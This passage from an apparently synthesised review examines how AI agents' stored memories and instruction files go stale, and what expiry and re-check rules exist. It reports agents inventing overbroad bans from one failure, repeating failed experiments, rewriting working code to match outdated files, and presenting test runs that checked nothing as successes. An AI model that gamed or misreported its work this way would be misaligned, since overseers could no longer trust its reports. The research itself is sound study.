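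The agent had tested rebalancing only in combination with that filter. A drop of 0.007 could also be partly chance, because each score comes from one training run. Li and colleagues list this noise as a limitation. Their remedy is to make the agent predict each score before the run and then use any error to revise its conclusions. In their illustration, the agent predicts a gain of 0.01, gets a loss and attributes it to the combination with the filter, so rebalancing remains an option. They adapted this illustration from another run on the same task, so it doesn't test the remedy.

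Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, found a similar ban in GemForge, a text game in which players combine ingredients to make gems. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and used EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions between games. It tried to fuse jade with opal and got worthless slag. By the fifth game, its instructions prohibited fusing second- or third-tier gems, although it had tried no other fusion and at least one of the prohibited ones would have worked.

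The agent scored 83 out of a possible 791 in that game, the same as in each of the previous two games. The ban therefore doesn't explain the low score by itself, but it did rule out one way to improve. In another run of GemForge, an agent with the same model wrote "never combine tier-3 gems" after a failed fusion and then kept repeating a plan worth 426 points.

These are single cases that researchers picked out of logs, so they show that such bans occur but not how often. Li and colleagues also caution that the EvoTest case doesn't explain differences in average scores between memory methods. The mistake still resembles the one in the tools/ note, where one harmless finding became a rule for a whole folder.

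### What agents lose by forgetting failures

Discarding negative conclusions can also lead agents to repeat failed experiments. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which agents at Amazon ran more than 220 experiments to improve book recommendations. One agent trained a model for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, at least six times across several runs, even though that setting had already failed because the model fitted its training data too closely.

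Experiments in that system took 6 to 52 minutes on one graphics processor, so the wasted time was modest. In a second system, an experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several processors. The agents there wasted about five experiments on settings already recorded as failures, or roughly 45 to 95 hours at the usual length.

Chandran and colleagues blame the repeats on the limited context window, the lack of memory of negative results across runs, and the agent's tendency to argue that "this time the context is different". But the agent's instructions already included a warning that 100 epochs caused overfitting and a direction not to test that setting again, and these didn't prevent the repeats. Agents can err by ignoring negative notes they should follow, as well as by trusting ones they should question.

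The agent's excuse would sometimes be correct. In the thumbnail example, the context was different eight months after the original dismissal because the server had begun to import the script. To tell whether the excuse is correct, an agent needs to know which conditions the old result depended on and whether any of them has changed. A bare instruction not to test something again includes neither piece of information.

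The game experiments also support keeping some memory. Li, Qiu and colleagues used three models to compare six approaches on 20 games with hidden rules. They scaled each game's scores so that 100 equals a reference score, usually the best possible one.

| What the agent carried into the next game | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete histories | 44.5 |
| Instructions rewritten by EvoTest | 43.7 |
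| Reflections on each game | 41.2 |
| Reasoning lessons from successes and failures | 39.3 |
| Workflows from successful games only | 34.6 |
| Nothing | 33.0 |

The approach that ignored failed games scored barely higher than carrying nothing over. It differs from the others in several ways, so this only weakly suggests that failures contain much of the useful information. Complete histories had the highest average score, but the ranking depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5, EvoTest scored 51.3 and complete histories 48.2, even though EvoTest had produced the mistaken ban in GemForge.

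The data-selection study by Li, Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In two tests, memory alone improved the basic agent's results by 0.44 and 1.71 points, despite its tendency to overgeneralise. Adding predictions improved them by a further 0.54 and 1.65 points. Predictions without memory helped little or not at all, perhaps because the agent had nowhere to keep the corrected conclusion.

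### When no result comes back

Most of these agents found out how well they had done. The household simulator reports whether the agent completed the chore, a game ends with a score, and a training run produces a measurement. Dismissing a security finding usually produces no such result. Wang and colleagues' selector chooses between kinds of advice by their past success, so it would have little to learn from dismissals.

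Keeping raw records would also help a security agent less, because a wrong dismissal looks the same as a correct one in its log. In the household tasks, the log shows which attempts failed, so a model can draw warnings from them.

Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deletes a record if the agent has used it several times with poor average results, and found that the rule's effect can depend on how reliably those results are judged. The rule raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when they judged results against the correct answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model did the judging. The driving agent showed the same pattern with smaller changes, while the hospital agent improved under both methods.

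The judge model lacked sufficient knowledge of the tasks and sometimes rejected good records. It also selected which cases to store in the first place, so its errors could affect the memory twice. A security team that uses a model to clean up its stored dismissals could have the same problem, because the team rarely has correct answers to check the model's choices against.

An experiment closer to a security agent's work would give agents a long series of findings whose true status the researchers know, but reveal the truth only when an agent raises an alarm. The researchers could then compare how many real problems the agents miss when they keep lessons, records, both or nothing. None of these studies did this, so their success rates can't predict how many problems a security agent would keep missing because of its memory.

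## Experiments: whether agents re-check what they remember

To correct its memory after a developer imports the thumbnail script into the web shop's server, the agent has to notice that the import undermines its note about tools/, choose to check the note without being asked, and change it so the next session doesn't load the same mistake. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and agents that manage one often fail at the next.

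### Noticing that a record no longer holds

A change can make a record wrong even if nothing in the change refers to that record. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict. In its example, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, then months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should stop planning bike commutes. The thumbnail import is the same kind of change, because the import line doesn't indicate who runs the scripts under tools/.

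The researchers wrote 400 such pairs of messages and inserted them into chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). In some pairs, both messages concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, the new message concerns a different fact that affects the old one, like the broken leg. The researchers then asked three questions about each pair: a direct one ("does the user still commute by cycling?"), one that took the old fact for granted, and an ordinary request, such as a commuting plan for the week.

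Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the ordinary models, with 55.2% of answers correct overall. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. These models are from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The table compares Gemini with CUPMEM, a memory system the researchers built.

| Question | Gemini, same fact | Gemini, related fact | CUPMEM, same fact | CUPMEM, related fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
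| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Makes an ordinary request | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini usually recognised an outdated fact when someone asked about it, but accepted the same fact when the question assumed it. The second case is closer to a stored dismissal, because an agent that loads "Only developers run the scripts under tools/" receives it as background to the task, and nobody asks whether it is still true.

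Retrieving the new information wasn't enough either. LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems tested, retrieved the new message for 77.5% of the questions in the first two rows. Even with the new message retrieved, it answered wrongly 99% of the time when the question assumed the old fact. LightMem could also correct its stored entries when each new message arrived. It found the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update.

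When CUPMEM saves new information, a model compares it with old records, including records in related areas of the user's life, and marks each one as current, stale, replaced or uncertain. CUPMEM then bases its answers on the current records. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. CUPMEM did less well on ordinary requests, where both of its scores were below Gemini's. It relies on a list of categories such as health and location, so a security version would need its own list, which might include which code runs where.

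Some of these inferences are debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a user who lives in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, but the user might be on holiday. An agent that drew such conclusions freely would reopen many sound dismissals.

#### When the store holds both versions

A simpler problem arises when memory contains an old and a new version of the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) collected 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and tested methods on 468 of them. When the memory software kept every version and searched by similarity, the first result was out of date for 53% of questions. Both versions name the cyclist, so they match the question about equally well.

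Murshed tried several fixes and gave the five best-matching statements to two language models, Qwen2.5 and GLM-4.6. The last four columns show how often each model answered correctly.

| Method | Current version ranked first | Qwen2.5 | GLM-4.6 | Qwen2.5, dates shown | GLM-4.6, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, rank by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Put the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
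| Overwrite the old version | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.0% |

Sorting results by date doubled the share of questions whose first result was current, but Qwen2.5 answered fewer questions correctly. The outdated statement was still in the list, and the model often chose it. The order of the statements contributed to the drop, because when the same five were reversed, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 13.9 points instead of falling by 22.9.

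A cleaner comparison used two methods that returned the same first result for every question. One kept old versions further down the list, and the other removed them. Qwen2.5 answered 32.7% of questions correctly with the old versions present and 98.3% without them. GLM-4.6 rose from 68.4% to 97.9%.

Showing the year beside each statement nearly closed these gaps and added almost no overhead, but it requires reliable dates, which the first section's note about tools/ lacked. Overwriting also cut the store from 995 statements to 467, but the software has to recognise that two statements concern the same fact. The method in the last row did this by looking for the subject's full name. When later statements used short forms such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the share of questions whose first result was current fell from 97.2% to 16.9%. With a method that also matched approximate spellings,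 the share was 71.4%.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, confirmed the harm from old versions in a small test. They gave models four statements, always including the current one, and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the other three statements were unrelated. When an outdated version replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 87.8% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Part of the drop may be because the "current" facts were invented. In one, Thomas Kyd is the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, so a model that chose the old statement was giving the true answer it had already learned.

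Dates and overwriting would help a security agent less, because the evidence against a dismissal is rarely a newer version of the dismissal. In Murshed's data, the latest statement about a cyclist's team is always the right one. With a dismissal about tools/, the evidence may be an import in server/upload.py, and someone has to infer what that import means for tools/.

### Choosing what to check

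An agent has to look in the right place before it can recognise a problem. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with agents that each managed growth at an invented software company. Every agent inherited six one-line memories, each linked to an archived source record, and could inspect only two of those records.

According to one memory, a discount had attracted 31% more new accounts, but renewals had fallen and the discount should not be used again. This advice was still right in some runs, but in others the archive contained a later record that withdrew it. The fall in renewals had been an analysis error, and the company had approved discounts to respond to price competition. Nobody had updated the memory, but any agent that inspected the source would see the correction directly below it.

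The agent first chose its two records. Three days later in the story, a competitor cut its prices again, and the agent had to pick one of five actions, including the discount. Nakayashiki counted a decision as correct if it agreed with the current record.

#### Where the inspections went

In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI inspected the discount record in 181 of 900 runs (20.1%). Picking two of the six records at random would have included it a third of the time. When Nakayashiki replaced the bad result and the advice with neutral text, the rate rose to 66.9%. The warning evidently made agents less likely to check the record that contained it.

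In 150 of these runs, the advice was out of date and the agents saw only the records they chose to inspect. They followed the old advice in 116 of those runs (77.3%). All 32 agents that inspected the discount record decided correctly, compared with only 2 of the 118 that didn't. So these agents could easily use the correction, but most never saw it.

Nakayashiki then replaced one of the agent's two chosen inspections with an inspection of the discount record. Correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. A company couldn't do this in practice, because it would have to know which memory was out of date, but the result shows how much the agents lost by using their two inspections on other records. When the advice was still valid, the forced inspection changed almost nothing.

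The result held up in repeated tests:

- With new wording, redirecting an inspection raised correct decisions from 38 to 147 out of 150.
- In a story about choosing a supplier, they rose from 38 to 130. A mistaken deadline in the text had given agents a separate reason to reject the supplier, and after Nakayashiki corrected it, the rise was from 36 to 146.
- With ten other models, they rose from 92 to 247 out of 250.
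- In a test of whether any forced record would help, correct decisions rose from 24 to 35 with an irrelevant record and to 145 with the discount record.

When the advice was out of date in the main experiment, Claude Opus 5 never inspected the discount record, while Claude Sonnet 5 inspected it in 76% of runs. In a later test, Sonnet 5's rate was only 36%, and Nakayashiki couldn't establish why.

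#### A larger budget

Nakayashiki also varied the number of records an agent could inspect. The last column shows the percentage-point increase in the rate of correct decisions from redirecting one inspection.

| Inspections allowed | Inspected the discount record | Expected from random choice | Gain from redirecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | Not tested |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 76.7 |
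| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 54.0 |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 10.7 |

The agents put the warning low on their list of records to check and reached it when they could inspect four of the six. An agent with 500 stored dismissals will rarely have time to check two-thirds of them, so the first two rows are probably the better guide to what it would do, though Nakayashiki never tested a larger store. The formula for re-check intervals assumes that every dismissal will be re-checked, but an agent that picks its own re-checks may leave the same dismissals until last every time.

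#### Dates and a one-sentence rule

Showing agents the date of the newest source record for each memory did little. Three of the six memories had newer records, including the one about the discount. Agents inspected the discount record in 19.3% of runs without the dates and 15.3% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. They inspected another memory's newer record more often, in 77.3% of runs instead of 61.3%, but it only confirmed what they already had. Nakayashiki calls the test inconclusive. Agents had also been told they would get the "original" record, so they may not have expected a newer one.

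A single sentence telling agents to prefer checking memories that limit or prohibit one of the actions under consideration worked much better. Three of the six memories in this test contained such a limit, and only the one about the discount was out of date. With two inspections, agents checked the discount record in 99.7% of runs instead of 10.0%, and correct decisions rose from 16 out of 150 to all 150.

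The rule led agents to check the warnings but hardly helped them tell which one was stale. With only one inspection, they chose the outdated warning, about discounts, 43.7% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three warnings. The test also favored the rule, because the outdated warning concerned the very action that the competitor's price cut made attractive. Nakayashiki compared the rule with one that checked the oldest memories first, which had no effect with one inspection. This is weak evidence about checking by age in general, since two other memories were older than the one about the discount.

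#### From prohibitions to dismissals

Nakayashiki studied memories that prohibit an action, whereas a stored dismissal gives an agent a reason not to investigate. The findings therefore apply to dismissals only by analogy, and there are reasons to expect that agents could re-check dismissals either more or less often than prohibitions.

In earlier work, Nakayashiki found that agents mostly check the memories that support their current plan. The warning about the discount supported no plan, and in the runs with outdated advice no agent initially intended to offer the discount. A dismissal supports the plan to approve the code and move on, so agents might check it more often. But a dismissal is also an assurance, and several models in Liu and Gao's audits scrutinised false assurances less than false alarms. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger by giving an agent a limited number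 of checks and a store of old dismissals.

The instructions also described the inherited memory as "generally reliable", which may have discouraged checking. The experiment shows what happens once advice is out of date, but it doesn't measure how often advice goes out of date. If that were very rare, the agents might have been right to use their inspections on other things.

### Outdated notes about code

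Coding agents load instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md at the start of every session, and these files go out of date as the code changes. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the file conflicted with the code. In one, the file's instruction was to report messages with the print function, while all the existing code used Python's logging module. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and OpenAI's Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) each added a feature to every project twice.

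The researchers then repeated all the runs with one sentence in the user's personal instruction file. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code to match the file | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
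| Choices that followed the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |

Claude Code noticed the conflict almost every time and still followed the file. In one reply, it treated the existing code as the problem, listing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md". Codex CLI's rewrites did more damage, and the project's original tests failed after 17 of the 20. With the added sentence, both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs, neither rewrote existing code, and every test passed.

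Xu and Wu attribute this to the way the model receives each source. Claude Code presents the file as an instruction, introduced with the words "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior", while the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The success of the sentence fits this explanation, since the sentence is itself an instruction, but a clear rule about conflicts might have helped for other reasons.

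The label "stale" also comes from the researchers, and an agent couldn't be sure it was correct. If a team had just decided to switch from print to logging, its file and code would disagree in the same way, but the file would be right. The study covers only projects in which the file is outdated. A developer who adopts the sentence might find that agents ignore new policies until someone converts the old code.

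Such a sentence could help the web shop's agent once it had opened server/upload.py and seen the import, but it wouldn't give the agent a reason to open that file. The result may also not apply to notes that an agent writes for itself, because Xu and Wu turned off that feature of Claude Code.

#### Three real stale lines

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) used three outdated lines from the instruction files of real projects. One was a command for running a group of tests in pyflow, a Python tool whose developers had moved those tests to another folder in July 2026. Another gave the steps for adding a component, and the third gave the location of a file. The maintainers had edited the three files 2, 4 and 13 times since the lines became outdated, without correcting the lines.

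The researchers introduced 22 bugs into these projects and had Claude Code fix them with two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They tested each bug with the line unchanged, corrected or removed, for 732 runs in total. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

| Outdated line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
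| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents followed a stale line when the task called for the information in it. Every fix to pyflow ended with a test run, so they nearly always used the test command. None of the bugs required the file in the last row, so the row doesn't show that agents would distrust a wrong location if they needed the file. Deleting a line was less effective than correcting it, because agents sometimes guessed the old folder from the structure of the code.

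Stale lines did little harm in any one run. Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. With the stale test command, Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls instead of 5.8, but this difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The researchers couldn't detect extra work in the other cases. Any extra work can still add up over time, because every later session loads the stale line again.

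Some failures were reported as successes. The stale command pointed to a test folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests and ended with an error. But agents had passed its output through another command that shortens it, and the system reported that the whole operation had succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the finished fix tested nothing. This resembles the cases that alert agents closed after their searches found no records.

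Agents got past the old path in 130 of the 133 runs that used it, typically within two further tool calls, but told the user about the mismatch in only 21 of those runs. No agent recommended correcting the line, and none edited the instruction file in any of the 732 runs. These omissions weren't disobedience, since the task was to fix a bug, but they leave the same obstacle for the next session.

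A wrong dismissal would be harder to recover from because following the old note about tools/ causes no error, whereas a missing folder forces the agent to look for the right one.

### Repairing the store

Some memory products try to replace or remove outdated records themselves. Murshed tested three of them, and a reconstruction of a published method called ERASE, on 150 facts. Graphiti marked the old version as invalid in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search didn't use the marks. When Murshed changed the search to use them, correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%. One release of Mem0 compared new memories with old ones, but a later release did not. A customer can't tell from a product's description whether its handling of outdated records affects what the agent reads.

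ERASE has a model keep, rewrite or delete the five stored facts nearest to each new one. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, 98.0% of answers were correct. With the smaller Qwen2.5, the method also deleted facts about people and organisations that the new information didn't mention, and no version of 13.3% of the facts appeared in the results. For stored dismissals, an unnecessary deletion would usually lead only to a repeated review. A bad rewrite could be worse because it might give the dismissal the wrong scope.

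#### Following the consequences of a change

One outdated fact can support several other records. *PACMI* (provenance-aware cascading memory invalidation) stores links between memories and uses them to find the records that depend on the outdated fact. It revives an idea from the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which recorded the justification for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when its justification failed.

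Its test cases all contain a chain of three memories, in which the first supports the second and the third relies on the second. The note about tools/ could form such a chain:

1. No server code calls tools/thumbnail.py.
2. Only developers run the scripts under tools/.
3. Ignore command-injection findings there.

Suppose the agent records that server/upload.py imports the script. A language model compares this new evidence with the stored memories and classifies it as replacing the first one, which becomes "superseded". The software then follows the links from that memory. The second memory becomes "needs verification", because it has lost its support but might still be true of other scripts. The third becomes "historical only", so it ranks lower when the agent looks for guidance on a current finding. A memory about command injection in another folder stays "active" even if its wording is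 similar, because no link connects it to the import.

This process never deletes text, which is useful for audits because someone may later want to know why the agent ignored a warning. In the same tests, a method that had a model rewrite old memories in place answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly.

On 300 questions about 100 invented cases, PACMI made 3 errors and the best competing method made 29. The tracing may have contributed little, since PACMI made 11 errors without it and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). A separate check for questions that assume an outdated fact mattered far more. Without it, PACMI got 50 of the 100 such questions wrong instead of 3. Like the separate verification call in Liu and Gao's experiments, this check makes the model test an old claim before using it. With the check,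 PACMI made 400 extra model calls, compared with 100 for the competing method.

The cases were too small for tracing to help much. Each had six old memories, and the model saw five entries at a time, so it nearly always saw the new evidence. With thousands of memories, an agent might retrieve the order to ignore findings without the import that undermines it, and the link between them would then matter more.

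The larger gap is that people gave PACMI a correct map of which memory depended on which, in test cases that all had the same structure. An agent would have to record these links itself when it writes a dismissal, and the web shop agent saved neither its evidence nor a link to it. Someone or something would also have to enter the import into memory as new evidence, which requires the same noticing that was difficult for models in the *STALE* tests.

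#### Keeping the evidence within reach

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, a system that instead lets the agent check a lesson when it is about to use it. Each lesson is stored with links to an account of why the original run succeeded or failed and to the complete log of that run. The agent starts with all the lessons and is instructed to open this evidence if a lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run, and again whenever an action fails.

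The researchers tested it on household chores, science experiments, crafting in Minecraft, customer service and everyday apps. They also measured harm by counting how often an agent failed a task that it usually solved without memory.

| What the agent had | Average score | Failures on tasks it usually solved |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to evidence | 90.2 | 4.5% |

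The 9.7% in the first row comes from running the agent again without memory, so chance alone causes many of these failures. Linked evidence reduced them more than lessons alone did, but each task cost 17% more.

Access to evidence may not explain the whole gain, because the agents given only lessons also lacked the instructions about when to check. Even in runs where WikiTrace's agents never opened the evidence, they outscored the agents given only lessons and reported using fewer lessons. The instructions may have made them more selective about which lessons to use.

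In the three test environments where the researchers counted this, agents opened the evidence in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. They outperformed agents with only lessons by 10.4 points when they opened the evidence because an action had failed or they doubted a lesson, and by 3.7 points when they opened it without such a reason. A security agent that follows a wrong dismissal rarely has a failed action to prompt it to check, so it would probably open the evidence less often and at less useful moments.

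WikiTrace also never edits or deletes a lesson, so an agent that discovers a mistake corrects it only for its current task, and the next agent starts with the same wrong lesson. In one Minecraft task, an agent opened the log of a successful run and found that a method one lesson had ruled out does work, but the lesson remained in the store.

An agent can learn from the log of an old run that a lesson was wrong or too broad from the start, but not what has changed since. If it read only the log behind the note about tools/, it would find that the search was sound, even though the note's claim was no longer true.

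## Rules for expiry and re-checking, and what each one catches

Agents seldom re-check stored dismissals unprompted, so teams need rules for reopening them. A rule can reopen a dismissal when a set date passes, when the code or its surroundings change, when the stated reason no longer holds, or when the record comes up in a random sample.

None of these events proves that the dismissal was wrong, so the software should reopen the finding but keep the record of the dismissal. The status field in the SARIF format would allow this. *Exclude suppressions reported by semgrep in the artifact* (Bhat) proposed a change to GitLab, a code-hosting service, that leaves suppressed findings out of a report unless the suppression's status is "underReview" or "rejected". With such a filter, a rule can reopen a finding by changing only the status in its record.

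### When a date passes

The simplest rule gives each dismissal an expiry date. Snyk's *Ignore*, a manual page for a vulnerability scanner, describes exceptions that last 30 days unless the user enters another date. Users can make an exception permanent by entering a date far in the future, such as 9999-01-01. But a date in the wrong format has the same effect, so a typo can cancel the expiry without anyone noticing. It would be safer to treat an unreadable date as already past.

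Other scanners make the expiry date optional. Trivy's *Filtering* describes an exception without a date as "always valid". Google's *Configuration* for OSV-Scanner gives two examples of ignored vulnerabilities, and both have the expiry line commented out. But some users want a reminder. KeithWM (2023) asked the developers of pip-audit, a scanner for Python packages, for temporary exceptions so that his team would "be forced to revisit the issue".

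The payment card industry requires dismissals to be re-checked every quarter. An approved vendor scans card-handling companies' internet-facing systems quarterly, and a company can dispute a finding as a false positive. The PCI Security Standards Council's *ASV Program Guide* (2010) forbids vendors to carry a dispute forward to the next quarterly scan. The company has to verify or resubmit the evidence, and the vendor has to evaluate it again. Qualys, one of these vendors, accepts an approved false positive for 90 days, according to its *Submit False Positive Requests*. If a later scan still detects the problem, the company fails until Qualys approves a new request.

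In *Set permanent PCI Scan Dispute?*, a customer of another vendor, Alert Logic, asked for a permanent exception because Microsoft required the setup that kept failing the scan. Staff refused, citing the Council's rule, and added that a permanent exception could hide a bad server that used a similar port.

#### Limits on "no such name"

DNS, the internet's naming system, has had time limits on negative answers for decades. When someone looks up a name that doesn't exist, a server stores the answer "no such name" so it doesn't have to ask again. The stored answer has to expire because somebody may register the name an hour later. Andrews (1998), in *Negative Caching of DNS Queries (DNS NCACHE)*, reports that limits of one to three hours work well and limits of more than a day cause problems, although the protocol allows up to 68 years.

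The standard also requires a server that passes on a stored answer to subtract the time it has already kept the answer from its remaining lifetime. Otherwise, two servers passing the answer back and forth would reset its lifetime each time, and the answer "could then live forever". Agent memory can have the same fault. If an agent summarises its notes in December and the software dates the summary December, a dismissal from March will look new. A copied or merged dismissal should keep the date of the oldest check behind it.

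A DNS server that gets no useful reply has weaker evidence than one that receives a "no such name" reply. Andrews allows the server to store such a failure for at most five minutes, and only for the exact question and the exact server it asked. By analogy, a dismissal based on an empty search should expire sooner and apply more narrowly than one based on positive evidence of a harmless cause.

*Negative Caching of DNS Resolution Failures* (Wessels, Carroll and Thomas, 2023) keeps the five-minute ceiling but recommends storing a failure for longer each time a retry fails. A server might store the first failure for 5 seconds, then increase the time after each failed retry. A team could similarly renew a dismissal for 30 days, then 60, then 120, as long as fresh re-checks keep agreeing with it. This saves effort on settled cases, but a mistaken dismissal would also get the longest intervals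 if every re-check repeated the error.

#### What dates catch and what they cost

An expiry date doesn't depend on guessing what might go wrong, so it can catch changes that leave no trace in the code, such as someone reconfiguring a firewall by hand. But it doesn't prompt a re-check until the date arrives.

A time limit means re-checking every dismissal, whether or not anything has changed. With 1,000 dismissals and a 90-day limit, a team would have to do about 4,060 re-checks a year. A person spending 15 minutes on each would need about 1,000 hours. At the prices Du and colleagues reported, a model could do them all for between about $4 and $490, although re-checks that search a whole repository would cost more. A team can use the interval formula to help decide which dismissals should have a longer limit.

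### When the code or its surroundings change

Reopening a dismissal only after a relevant change avoids most of that work, but someone has to decide which changes are relevant. Most tools consider only the flagged code. According to GitHub's *SARIF support*, the service matches findings across scans by fingerprint, rule and file path. The standard fingerprint comes from the context of the flagged location, according to GitHub's *About SARIF output*. A dismissal tied to it can lapse when someone edits that code. It can also lapse when someone moves the file, because a new path closes the old alert and opens a new one.

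ESLint, a checker for JavaScript code, instead stores the number of existing findings for each rule in each file (ESLint, *Introducing bulk suppressions*, 2025). If a file had two findings under a rule and now has five, ESLint reports all five, because the count doesn't show which ones are new. Developers then have to look at the old findings again. A rule like this would have exposed the Python test file in which a single comment came to hide 56 more warnings. It misses a new problem, though, if a developer has fixed another of the same kind in that file, because the count stays the same.

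#### When the warning disappears

A tool can also report when a dismissed warning stops occurring. The programming language Rust added this feature in 2024 (Rust Blog, *Rust 1.81.0*). A programmer writes `expect` next to code to silence a warning there, and the compiler gives a new warning if the old one would no longer appear. In an example from Rust's *Static UNFULFILLED_LINT_EXPECTATIONS*, the programmer expects a warning that the variable `x` is unused, but the code prints `x`, so the compiler reports that the expectation failed. Clippy, an additional Rust checker, can flag ordinary suppressions that could use `expect` instead, and can flag ordinary suppressions that lack a written reason.

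ESLint's *Bulk Suppressions* describes a stricter version, in which the run fails until someone removes the unused entries from the baseline. Users found this too rigid, and ESLint (2025) added an option that lets the run pass with unused entries.

Removing an unused suppression promptly stops it from later hiding a new warning, as some did in Hu and colleagues' study. But automatic clean-up can also delete suppressions that are still needed. A GitHub user describes running ESLint with its slow rules switched off to get a quick answer. Every suppression of a slow rule then looks unused, and the automatic fix deletes it. The warnings return at the next full run, so this mistake wastes work but doesn't hide a problem.

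#### Changes in other files

A change in another file can leave the fingerprint, the count and the expected warning unchanged, so to catch such changes a team has to list in advance which files matter to which records. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a similar list for a multiplayer simulation with 108,000 lines of code. It specifies which specialist agent the coding agent should call when a task touches certain files. A change to the network code, for example, goes to a particular reviewer. The web shop could add a rule that reopens dismissals under tools/ whenever a change under server/ adds an import.

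Vasilopoulos also treats an agent's inconsistent output as a sign that one of its documents is missing or stale. By the same logic, if two sessions disagree about a finding, that would be a reason to reopen its dismissal. The evidence is one developer's experience with one project, and Vasilopoulos makes no causal claims.

### When the stated reason stops holding

A more precise rule keeps a dismissal only while the fact that made the finding harmless remains true. Most records state this fact in a form that software stores but never tests. In one of Trivy's examples, a VEX statement hides a critical vulnerability in a database library, with the reason code "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path". Whoever wrote the statement chose that label, and Trivy hides the finding without checking which code runs. Trivy's own ignore file has a field for a written reason, but Trivy doesn't use it to filter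 findings.

Some reasons would be easy to test. Another Trivy example dismisses a finding about tar, a program that bundles files, because "The vulnerable configuration is not enabled". A script could check this by reading the configuration. One of Google's examples relies on the claim that the company has written no external web servers in the language Go, which a code search could check after every change.

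Pigweed's assertions are tested reasons already in use, but they check values inside a running program. For a claim about which code uses which, a text search may be enough. The reason in the web-shop example becomes testable when the agent writes it as "nothing outside tools/ imports it". This command lists the Python lines that would contradict it:

```
git grep -n -e 'tools[./]thumbnail' -e 'from tools import' -- '*.py' ':!tools/'
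```

If the company runs the search on every proposed change, the dismissal can stand for as long as the search finds nothing. The test must also fail when the search can't run properly. A search that stops with an error prints no matching lines, so a script that checks only for matches would count it as a pass. An unreadable date causes a similar problem in Snyk, where it makes an exception permanent. A team can add a fake import once to confirm that the test fails.

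A failed test shows only that the reason for the dismissal no longer holds. If a developer imports the script into an automated test that never handles customers' files, the finding will come back even though it is still harmless. The finding can also become dangerous while the dismissal's test still passes. The search would miss a program that builds the script's name at runtime, or a scheduled job that exists only on the server. The test would also pass if developers began running the script on pictures emailed by customers, even though an attacker could choose the file names.

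Running the search takes seconds of computer time, so most of the work is in writing it. One test can also protect several records. If other dismissals depend on the same fact, the software can mark them for re-checking at the same time, as PACMI does with linked memories.

### When a random draw picks the record

Under the card-industry guide, vendors with automatic quality checks should regularly pick random scan reports for manual review. Vendors may not remove disputes from a report, so these samples can include dismissed findings. The Council also reviews reports from each vendor at least every two years. An audit of stored dismissals would apply random sampling to individual records instead of whole reports.

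A team can sample hidden findings only if its tools keep them. securescan's *Suppression*, the manual of a small scanner, describes a tool that labels each hidden finding with the mechanism that hid it: a comment in the code, a configuration rule or the baseline. One option turns off all three for an audit. The baseline file contains no dates, so that identical scans produce identical files. An auditor who wants to focus on old entries would have to look up their age in the version history.

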